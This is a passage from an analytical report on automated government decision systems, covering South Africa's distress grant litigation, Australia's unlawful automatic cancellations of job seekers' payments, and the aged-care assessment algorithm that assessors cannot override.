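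Many eligible people do not apply, so their income is never checked. The government estimated that 18.3 million people in the age group had incomes below the limit. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million of them. If the government's estimate is right, at least 4.3 million eligible people did not apply that month, and no count of refusals would include them.

### The High Court's ruling

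The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, brought the case in 2023 with #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities to defend their right to social security. They filed 79 personal testimonies, according to Daily Maverick (2026). One woman who had lost the grant wrote, "I can no longer support my daughter or my own self." Twala noted that the government had not contradicted the applicants' evidence about the databases.

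The judge accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud and waste, but held that they must be reasonable and must not keep eligible people out.

The government had argued that the online application form was quick and that a person without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or the local chief. Twala replied that many poor people have no smartphone or internet access and that rural areas may have no signal. Applicants for other grants could get help from SASSA staff in person. The order therefore added the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the regulation.

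Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable. The government wanted applicants to keep their own entries up to date, which Judge Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He struck down both the database checks and the bank checks. SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports, and Twala pointed out that some applicants share an account with relatives or have no account.

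The applicants also wanted the court to remove two questions from the online form, one about how people usually obtain basic necessities and the other about all money they received in the past month. Twala kept both because the answers can help identify real income. Under the court's definitions, officials must then disregard any sums that are not income or financial support.

The government conceded during the case that the tribunal's rules were too narrow. The regulation had stated that an applicant "may not" submit new evidence, and the court deleted the word "not".

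Between 10 and 15 percent of approved applicants were not receiving their money each month, so the court also ordered SASSA to investigate and produce a plan within four months. It struck down a rule that would have let SASSA stop paying eligible people once the year's budget ran out. It declared both the R370 grant and the R624 limit too low and ordered a plan to raise them over time, but left the government to set the amounts.

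### Scale, fraud and a fixed budget

The government's lawyers defended automation before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the department, said the system had about 15 million people in it and that having staff process them would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. Under the regulations that the High Court struck down, people could appeal only on evidence they had already submitted.

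The Treasury regards the bank check as the most reliable evidence of what a person has to live on. Without it, the Treasury says, the grant would in effect go to everyone. The High Court's order left SASSA some means of checking, since applicants must still declare their income and answer the form's questions. But applicants can lie on the form, and the court did not say how officials should verify the answers.

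SASSA could keep the bank check and ask applicants to explain any deposits that put them over the limit. Staff would then deal with far fewer than 15 million people. It would still be a lot of work, because SASSA turned down 5.7 million applications in March 2023 alone, though not all because of deposits.

Funding is the harder problem. The Treasury told the High Court that government spending would exceed revenue by R321.6 billion in 2024/25 and that the country has a small tax base. It warned that leaving gifts and loans out of income could raise the cost of the grant to R60 billion a year. At R370 a month, that would pay for about 13.5 million people, roughly 5 million more than receive the grant now. The judgment also describes the R60 billion as an increase, but an increase that large would pay for well over the 18.3 million people the government believes are eligible. If R60 billion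 is the total, the Treasury's warning implies that the broad definition of income keeps up to 5 million people off the grant.

Wrongful refusals can also shrink the budget that the government then cites as a constraint. The Treasury reduced the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24 after approvals fell, and to R33.6 billion the following year. It told the court that it bases the budget partly on what SASSA spent the year before, so refusing eligible people makes the programme appear to need less money.

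Twala concluded that the government was deliberately using the barriers to save money. The Institute for Economic Justice's *UBIC Briefing Note SASSA conditions* (2025) also argues that the Treasury's cap forced officials to keep approvals low, and that the Treasury is now pressing for similar procedures in other grants. The Treasury denies any improper motive and says the online system exists to prevent fraud and exclude people who don't qualify.

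Jason Brickhill, who represented the two organisations at the appeal, argued that a government that cannot afford to pay all eligible applicants should say so and change the criteria openly. A lower income limit would also exclude poor people, but it would exclude the ones with the highest incomes. The bank check excluded Nomsa, who had no income, because her cousin had used her account.

### The appeal

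In March 2025, Twala (2025) gave the government leave to appeal. At the hearing, the judges focused on the online form. Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone", and Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when online applications began. The Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, pointed to self-help kiosks at SASSA offices, call centres and outreach programmes. Brickhill replied that in-person applications would add an option for a minority without replacing the online system.

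The department had made a weaker argument in its written papers. It took the organisations' reliance on complaints that applicants posted on X as proof that applicants could get online, but people who cannot get online would not have posted there.

The two sides also disagree about what the ruling would cost. Marcus estimated R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the government raised the grant and the income limit. In March 2025 the grant's annual cost was R35.2 billion. Brickhill said the Treasury had given the court the most expensive possibilities and that recipients wanted smaller increases, closer to inflation. The R20 rise in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1 percent of the social assistance budget.

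The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026. If the government loses, it wants at least 12 months before the regulations lapse. It has extended the grant to March 2028 while it prepares a permanent basic income support policy. Damons reports that the department has finished its work on that policy, but the Treasury insisted that the department wait for the judgment before seeking further approval. The department hopes to send the policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027 and will have to revise it if the court rules against the regulations.

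## Australian job seekers' cancelled payments: a discretion missing from the software

In April 2022, the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling unemployed people's benefits. From then on, an official had to consider a person's circumstances before stopping the payment. Nobody changed the software, and it went on cancelling payments without that step until July 2024. The main account of what went wrong is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025).

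### Eight failures

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must complete tasks known as mutual obligations. They have to agree to a job plan, apply for a minimum number of jobs, attend appointments and accept suitable work. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who don't complete these tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on the financial penalties. For most people, a contractor known as a provider sets the tasks and reports any failures.

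If a person misses a task without a reason the provider considers valid, such as illness or domestic violence, the provider records a demerit. Penalties build up, and it usually takes eight failures before the payment is cancelled, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*.

| Failure | What usually follows |
|---|---|
| First | A demerit, and a move from the "Green Zone" to the "Warning Zone" |
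| Third | The provider interviews the person to check that they can manage the tasks |
| Fifth | Services Australia makes its own assessment, and anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone" |
| Sixth | The person loses one week's payment |
| Seventh | The person loses two weeks' payment |
| Eighth | Services Australia cancels the payment |

After a cancellation, the person has to apply again and receives nothing for four weeks. In 2025 the main unemployment payment was usually between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

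### From "must" to "may"

Liam, an invented job seeker who lives with his partner, is in the Penalty Zone and has already lost three weeks' pay. He oversleeps, misses a morning appointment with his provider and turns up that afternoon. An official at Services Australia talks to him and decides that oversleeping is not a reasonable excuse.

Before April 2022, the official had to cancel Liam's payment. Under the amended law, the official could agree that Liam had no excuse and still let him keep it. The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill said a penalty might have no practical effect or might not be appropriate. It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

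In practice, the official entered the failure into the computer system, which immediately cancelled the payment. At the 2025 rate, Liam would lose A$1,430.20 over the four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system constrained officials from making the further decision the law required, and that they did not attempt it. An official therefore looked at every case, but only to decide whether the person had an excuse.

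The cancellations were unlawful because neither an official nor the program assessed whether cancellation was the right response. Automation was not unlawful in itself, because social security law lets the head of DEWR use computer programs to make decisions.

Whether someone has a reasonable excuse depends on why they missed the task, but the discretion also lets an official consider how losing the payment would affect them. DEWR's *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration*, the rules for its later review of these cases, makes this distinction and acknowledges that the old process did not allow for the discretion. But most of the circumstances reviewers look for under these rules, including homelessness, illness, violence and caring duties, come from the existing legal list of reasonable excuses. Considering the discretion would therefore have mattered most to people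 like Liam, who had no excuse but did not deserve to lose a month's income.

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the system cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. About 46 percent of them were First Nations people, who made up an average of 16 percent of those using the providers' services. The missing discretion alone does not explain this gap, because demerits and earlier assessments had already determined who was in the Penalty Zone. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading.

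### Why nobody noticed

DEWR had asked for the amendment, believing the new wording would only bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy team assumed the department's lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required, and did not consider how it would affect automated decisions.

In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to Parliament a month later.

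Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR tested the software before each release against its business rules, the department's own description of what the system should do. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was not satisfied that these tests also checked the software against the law. Services Australia had a team to investigate serious harm to customers and a system for spotting decisions that legislation did not support. Neither was likely to catch this error, because the agency assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

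The cancellation step matched the law when the framework began in 2018, but on 8 April 2022 the law changed and the code did not. Robodebt had also departed from the law, but government lawyers had warned about its method before it started. Here, anyone who read the Act would have concluded that officials were considering each person's circumstances. The cancellation letter would not have corrected that impression, because its template said only that the person had no reasonable excuse.

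To find the fault, someone had to compare the Act with what happened after an official recorded a failure. One way would have been to count the people who reached the cancellation stage without a reasonable excuse and still kept their payments. The software kept that count at zero for more than two years, though officials using their discretion would probably have spared someone in that time.

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement, and did not tell the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped them in September 2023, but concluded that by March it knew enough to act. By continuing until July, DEWR left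 job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

The 2022 law had also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. The framework was still not in place when the Ombudsman reported three years later. DEWR said it had delayed its draft after the Robodebt inquiry so that the framework would fit new government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later if necessary.

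### Repairing the system

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations. He told DEWR to keep these cancellations on hold until it had fixed the errors, and to issue the overdue framework. He asked both agencies to set out who must check automated systems when a law changes, to train decision-makers in administrative law every year, and to keep checking that the penalties complied with the law. He also asked them to plan how to find errors and compensate people on a large scale, and to correct harmful automated errors quickly and tell his office about them promptly. Both agencies accepted the recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

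Ongoing checks of whether the software followed the law could have caught this fault. Training officials would have done little on its own, because the system cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure.

The system also had other defects. Two earlier faults had kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long, and repairing them created another, which led to 99 incorrect penalties. In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the software for DEWR. Deloitte found that the software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law, and could not give assurance that the decisions were sound.

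DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations to judge whether an official who had used the discretion would probably have decided not to cancel the payment. If so, DEWR paid the person for the four weeks they had lost. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds of the total, and 604 people had received A$872,963.80 between them, or about A$1,445 each. This suggests that considering the discretion would often have changed the result, though reviewers could also use information that the original officials did not have.

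The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), his second report on the framework, found this approach unfair. People whom DEWR did not initially compensate had to gather evidence about events up to three years old, although the agencies had made the error. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when the cancellation had happened. DEWR argued that the compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual loss. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR should have asked people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

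### What officials knew about the person

The second report also examined the evidence officials had when they made penalty decisions. Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures by people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27 percent after talking to the person. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about what the person had to do or when, at 21 percent each.

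Officials often learned about people's circumstances late. From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people whose demerits had put them at risk of entering the Penalty Zone. It found that 51 percent could not manage the tasks their providers had set. In 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before.

The providers' notes that the Commonwealth Ombudsman saw were brief and generic. In the examples his office reviewed, the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and whether they would share personal details with an official they had never dealt with. If Services Australia changes the software to add a step for discretion, an official who has only such notes will still have little information to weigh.

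People could also lose money while they waited to explain. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended a payment as soon as a provider reported a failure. People in the other zones had five business days to respond first. The Ombudsman recommended reviewing this difference and ideally giving everyone the five days. Several of his eight recommendations concerned DEWR's weak supervision of providers. For example, when DEWR had too little data to judge a provider on a measure, it gave a "moderate" rating, meaning the provider was meeting expectations.

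### The penalties return

On 26 October 2026, DEWR brought back two of the penalties it had paused. It can again suspend the payments of people who refuse work, and cancel the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. This power to cancel is separate from the one whose discretion was missing from the software, but the software had also applied it wrongly, counting the four weeks from the wrong notice and giving people two days too few to respond.

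This power also affects far more people. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the restored rules in one year before the pause. The centre and other groups on DEWR's advisory panel objected to the restart because DEWR had not answered their questions.

The cancellations for persistent failures remain on hold, and DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027. Its secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026 that the government had committed to involving humans in key parts of the process and to using discretion properly where the law requires it. Officials were already involved, so the value of that commitment depends on whether they can now decide not to cancel a payment.

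In October 2026 DEWR began inviting people affected by incorrect cancellations to claim compensation, including for non-financial losses. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft, more than four years after Parliament required it.

### Mr D and the missing reason

*What if the computer is wrong?* (September 2025) covers the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation of a related failure at the Department of Home Affairs, which handles immigration. The mistake involved a visa rather than a benefit, but it left a family without an income.

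Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children, applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa while he waited. Home Affairs refused the protection visa, and he appealed to a tribunal, which split the family's case between two of its divisions. One division overturned the refusal and sent his application back to Home Affairs to reconsider. Three months later, the other division dealt with his wife's case and noted that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the first division had already decided it.

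Home Affairs recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but left out the reason. In October 2023 that entry triggered the automatic cancellation of Mr D's bridging visa under a rule for people who had not appealed lawfully, although he had appealed lawfully and won. His employer suspended him because he no longer had the visa, and his family had no income for more than two months.

Mr D's lawyer sent Home Affairs the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. Home Affairs told Mr D to apply for one, then rejected his application on the mistaken ground that he had no valid protection visa application awaiting a decision. It rejected his next application because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although it had all the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful and to revoke it. When he complained, it told him that it could not review a decision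 once made and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter.

Each time, staff treated the cancellation as settled and judged his new request on that basis. They did not compare the cancellation with the tribunal's decision, although Home Affairs had both. Home Affairs granted Mr D a bridging visa on his third application and told him that his visa status "has been corrected", but did not apologise or explain. It also did not tell him that he could claim compensation, and told the Ombudsman that the details were on its website.

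Home Affairs agreed to all six of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations. It would apologise for the cancellation and the two rejected applications, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and deal with any claim quickly. It would also review how staff record tribunal decisions and find out why the correction had taken more than two months.

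## Australia's home-care assessments: a result the assessor may not change

The officials who cancelled job seekers' payments had legal discretion that their software gave them no way to use. People who assess older Australians for care at home have nearly the reverse problem. Their software has an override function, but since 1 November 2025 the government has told them that the law does not let them use it to change how much ongoing help a person gets.

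The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing runs the software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Its results determine who gets help under Support at Home, a programme that began on the same day under a new Aged Care Act. Assessors completed 524,000 aged care assessments of all kinds in 2024–25, according to GEN Aged Care Data's *Assessments for aged care*. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

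### From an interview to a budget

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the tool. Depending on those answers, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests of matters such as mobility, memory and continence. One algorithm determines whether the person gets no ongoing help at home, basic services under a separate scheme, or one of eight funding levels under Support at Home. Another algorithm gives Support at Home clients a priority category, which affects how soon they get the money. An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision.

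The funding algorithm has three layers, according to *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails and briefing papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law.

| Layer | What it considers | Did the Aged Care Rules 2025 set it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the person can and cannot do | Yes |
| Met needs | How well the person's needs are already covered | Yes |
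| Compounding factors | Complications that set the person apart from others with similar function and help | No, the Rules left out the equations |

HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists this process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence. But the compounding factors enter through regression equations whose weights come from data. In that respect the tool resembles Idaho's budget spreadsheet.

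Valerie, a hypothetical 74-year-old, has motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the muscles. She can still walk a short distance, and her husband cooks and helps her to wash. The assessor records what she can do that day and what help she has, and the algorithm puts her at level 3. The assessor has seen the disease before, expects her to need personal care every day within a few months, and would therefore have chosen level 4.

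Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a care provider's guide, lists yearly budgets from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8 when the programme began. It describes daily personal care as typical of level 4. The assessor's choice would have given Valerie

29,696 − 21,966 = A$7,730 more a year, or about A$149 a week.

If an hour of personal care costs A$100, she goes without an hour and a half of help each week. The assessor's forecast affects the level only if one of the tool's questions captures it. The department's guidance uses a move from level 3 to level 4 as its example of an override assessors should not make.

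### How assessors lost the override

HelloCare reports that the department's May 2025 guide, issued a few months before the programme started, let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result and encouraged them to consider the person's goals. That October, a new manual from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025) replaced the guide and told assessors to stop referring to it.

The emails show that a senior official circulated points on the override on 14 October. She noted that under the Act a decision about someone's level must follow "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". Her colleagues were still exchanging comments on example scenarios on 19 and 20 October. The department blacked out most of that discussion under exemptions for legal advice and internal deliberation, so the public cannot see which alternatives officials considered.

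On 31 October, the day before the programme began, the department issued an updated manual and prepared a script for calls to the organisations that employ the assessors. Assessors who planned to recommend ongoing help at home had to accept the level the tool produced. They could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as care at the end of life. The software would prompt them for a reason, and the department would monitor these overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the organisations as part of managing their contracts. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. But the audit office values those five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion, so the organisations had good reason to discourage their staff from overriding the tool.

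The script came with answers to likely questions. One question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, though assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests. Another was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer listed the three layers and said that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding, but it did not mention hardship.

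The department's reading of the law seems to be right. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Robodebt's averaging, by contrast, was unlawful from the start. However, the government wrote the Rules and could have written them differently. Since the Act refers to "methods or procedures" as well as criteria, it may even allow a procedure that includes a clinician's judgement.

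### Signs of wrong results

By April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes people the tool rated as needing less support than they already received. A lower rating can be correct for someone who has recovered from an operation, but it is hard to justify for someone whose condition only gets worse. An expert who helped design the system is also unhappy with it, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

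People with motor neurone disease became a prominent example of the problem. In MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), the charity's chief executive, Clare Sullivan, said the system was harmful to people with the disease, "not just flawed". In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with the disease who had sought more support, and said he was increasingly concerned that assessors could not override the algorithm.

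The design of the tool makes these complaints plausible. It measures how a person functions at the time of the interview, and if their disease progresses quickly, that measurement can be out of date within weeks. Few of the people in the 22,002 trial assessments used to develop the algorithm are likely to have had motor neurone disease, so the disease probably had little influence on the equations.

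The tests can also introduce errors, and the risk grows with the number of tests a person takes. If each test gave the right score 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 11 were right would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57 percent. With four tests, it would be about 81 percent. The 11-test figure overstates the problem, because most people do not take every test and a wrong score does not always change the level.

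Clients have 28 days after a decision to ask the department to reconsider it. According to the Aged Care Guide, reviewers ruled on 224 decisions, affirming 92 and changing or setting aside 132 (59 percent). Another 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing.

That is a high proportion, but people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it. The figures also do not separate faults in the algorithm from wrong answers an assessor entered. They leave out everyone who accepted a low level because they were too ill or tired to object.

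The opposition politician Webster says in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that review requests rose nearly sixfold in a year. Some of that increase may have come from the start of a new programme, since people new to the rules have more to query.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, wrote in the *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) that several features of Support at Home too often speed up older people's decline. These include flaws in the tool, long waits, higher prices, the structure of clients' co-payments and too much reliance on hardship processes. Because these causes act together, the tool's share of the harm is hard to isolate.

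### The case for a fixed result

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Without one, an assessor might give a client level 4 while a more generous colleague gives someone with identical needs level 5. The second client would get A$10,001 more a year, leaving less for people still waiting. American disability judges, who have much more freedom, differ widely in how often they approve claims.

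The department also maintains that assessors still use their clinical judgement, because they decide what to record and which tests to use. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the system, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Rae was right that the algorithm needs an assessor to supply its data, but Valerie's assessor could record every answer accurately and still disagree with the level it assigns.

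The department argues that the algorithm is sound, citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to refine the classification rules. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

A trial of the questions can show whether assessors can complete the form, and it supplies data for building a formula, but it doesn't test whether the formula gives people the right level of care. That requires comparing the formula's results with another measure of need, such as the judgement of clinicians who have not seen its results. At a Senate hearing in 2026, officials confirmed that nobody had trialled the algorithm live before it began deciding people's care. The Aged Care Guide reports that the department also had not consulted care providers or consumer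 advocates before it removed the override.

The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed the 2023 trial data for the department, and its report is among the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing documents. The reviewers examined the data but not the models the department would build from them. They considered the data mainly as a basis for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding, and they called such a trial period prudent. They understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to decide how far a person should keep the final say. Their brief did not cover whether the system would work well enough to operate without that person.

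The trial data also had gaps. The tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression each covered fewer than 3 percent of participants, or fewer than about 660 people, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. Equations that use such tests therefore rest on data from far fewer than 22,000 people.

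The department also lost a source of information when assessors could no longer override the algorithm. When an assessor overrides a result and gives a reason, the department learns where a clinician disagrees with the algorithm. The department promised to monitor the algorithm's results, but records of the levels assessors had to accept do not show which ones they thought were wrong.

### What the Ombudsman found

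The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. At first his office examined complaints about the tool but did not directly investigate the algorithm, and MND Australia warned that this could miss the central problem. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, the human rights and age discrimination commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people.

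In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He was concerned that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not learn how particular answers produced a particular level. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

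His criticism therefore applies even if errors are rare. If the algorithm were right for 99 people in 100, the remaining person would still need an explanation and somebody with the power to correct the result. But the report cannot show whether the tool generally underestimates people's needs, as the opposition says.

He recommended legislation that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

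### Two recommendations from Robodebt

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was that people should have a way to seek review of an automated decision and a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and that the business rules and algorithms should be public. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

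Officials knew about the recommendation on access before the programme started. In an email of 19 October 2025, one of them wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model", but acknowledged that the Rules did not contain the regression equations. A year later, the Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a specialist could follow the equations easily enough, but only after seeing them. Idaho's critics were in the same position until a court made the state hand over its spreadsheet.

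On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that independent specialists could use it to work out people's results. Whether they can is a useful test of the disclosure. If an expert enters Valerie's answers and gets level 3, Valerie can find out which answers kept her below level 4 and whether any of them is wrong. She could not do that with only a general description of the three layers.

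It is harder to blame the health department alone for the lack of the recommended audit body, because a body that oversees automated decisions across government needs powers and money that the department cannot grant by itself. Still, the department could have commissioned an independent audit of its own algorithm before relying on it.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt because assessors cannot change its result even when they disagree with it. Centrelink staff who noticed false debts also lacked the power to correct them. The comparison is weaker in other respects, since the home-care tool has a legal basis and an assessor speaks to each person before it produces a result.

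### Parliament and the promised reviews

In 2026, twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling on the government to restore human oversight. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, then introduced a bill to do so, co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to be more transparent and allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since 1 November 2025.

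The bill covers only underestimates, so an assessor could use the new power to raise a level but not to lower one. Each override would add to the programme's cost or lengthen the wait for someone else. The Ombudsman's broader wording would let a delegate correct any clinically inappropriate result, including one that was too high.

Just before the Senate voted, the government announced that it would allow human intervention in "outlier" cases. The Senate still passed the bill at the start of July, over the governing Labor Party's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised to develop a new form of oversight over the winter, while the opposition said only legislation could guarantee human review. *'Damning admission'* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the concession did not satisfy critics, who said the tool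 was leaving some people waiting too long.

A process for outliers could help someone with a rare disease whose result is obviously wrong. It may do less for a person whose level is one step too low. Level 3 would not look strange for Valerie, who can still walk and whose husband helps her, but she would lose A$7,730 a year.

The department also gave assessors a way to edit an assessment after completing it. An expert quoted by The Medical Republic called this an inefficient workaround that avoided the deeper questions about the tool. Editing helps when an answer was wrong. But if every answer is accurate and the level is still too low, an assessor can raise it only by recording something untrue. Any such edits would corrupt the data the department uses to refine the algorithm.

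On 17 August the television programme Four Corners broadcast an investigation of the tool. The next day the Senate passed a motion demanding that the government abolish it, according to *Labor humiliation* (2026), a press release from the Australian Greens, who proposed the motion. A Senate motion does not bind the government. Ruston's bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority and moved to shut down debate on the bill.

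In late November, a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care and driving up costs, and called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. Scoring can delay care by putting a person in too low a priority category, or by assigning the wrong level, if the person then asks for a new assessment and rejoins the queue. Even a correct funding level is of limited use to someone who cannot afford their contribution. The committee also wants the government to review how much clients pay towards their own care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

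At the start of December 2026, assessors still could not change a funding level or a priority category. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. How much it helps will depend on who may refer a case, what counts as exceptional, and whether the reviewer may choose a different level.

The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could ask clinicians to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results. This would show how often the clinicians and the tool disagree, in which direction, and for which conditions, which the Ombudsman did not measure.

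## What the six systems left out, and why

A decision can leave out a fact because the agency never collects it, it carries no weight, the law excludes it, or the person who knows it has no power to act on it. All four reasons appear among the six systems, and several systems combine two.

| System | What it left out | How | Who had to prove what | Someone the rule did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
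| Robodebt | When people earned their income | Collected, no weight | Recipients had to disprove the debt with old payslips | A worker who lost his job in December owed money for the months he had no income |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Payments the parent could prove; good faith | Collected, no weight; courts read the law as barring a partial award | Parents had to prove they had paid every bill | A parent with one missing receipt repaid the whole year |
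| Arkansas and Idaho home care | Needs that the scored answers missed | No weight; assessors could not change the result | Recipients had to show a faulty notice or answer (Arkansas) or a danger to health and safety (Idaho) | An amputee had "no foot problems" |
| South African distress grant | Whose money a deposit was | Never collected | Applicants had to appeal without new evidence | A woman who passed on her grandmother's money lost a month's grant |
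| Australian job seekers' payments | Whether cancellation was the right response | Known, no power to act | The person had to show a reasonable excuse | A man who arrived hours late lost four weeks' pay |
| Australian home-care assessments | The assessor's own judgement of need | Known, but the law bars a change | Clients had to request a review within 28 days | A woman with a fast-moving disease got the level that suited her on the day of the interview |

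Only the South African agency didn't have the information its decisions left out. Centrelink had people's fortnightly reports, Dutch parents had often sent in most of their receipts, and in the other three systems an official or assessor had met or spoken to the person. Collecting more data would have helped little in those five systems unless the agency also changed the rule or let officials or assessors use what they knew.

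### Proxies and irregular lives

Yearly income is a good guide to fortnightly income for someone in a steady job. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford points out that it is a poor guide for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. One tax year can therefore include months of both full-time work and full-time study.

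Robodebt's planners also used mismatches between tax and benefit records as a proxy for money owed, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They assumed that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches meant a large sum could be recovered. But officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year involved, and had probably found most of the money.

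The other proxies also work best for people whose lives are stable: grant applicants who don't share their accounts, disabled people who already had enough help, and older people whose health changes slowly.

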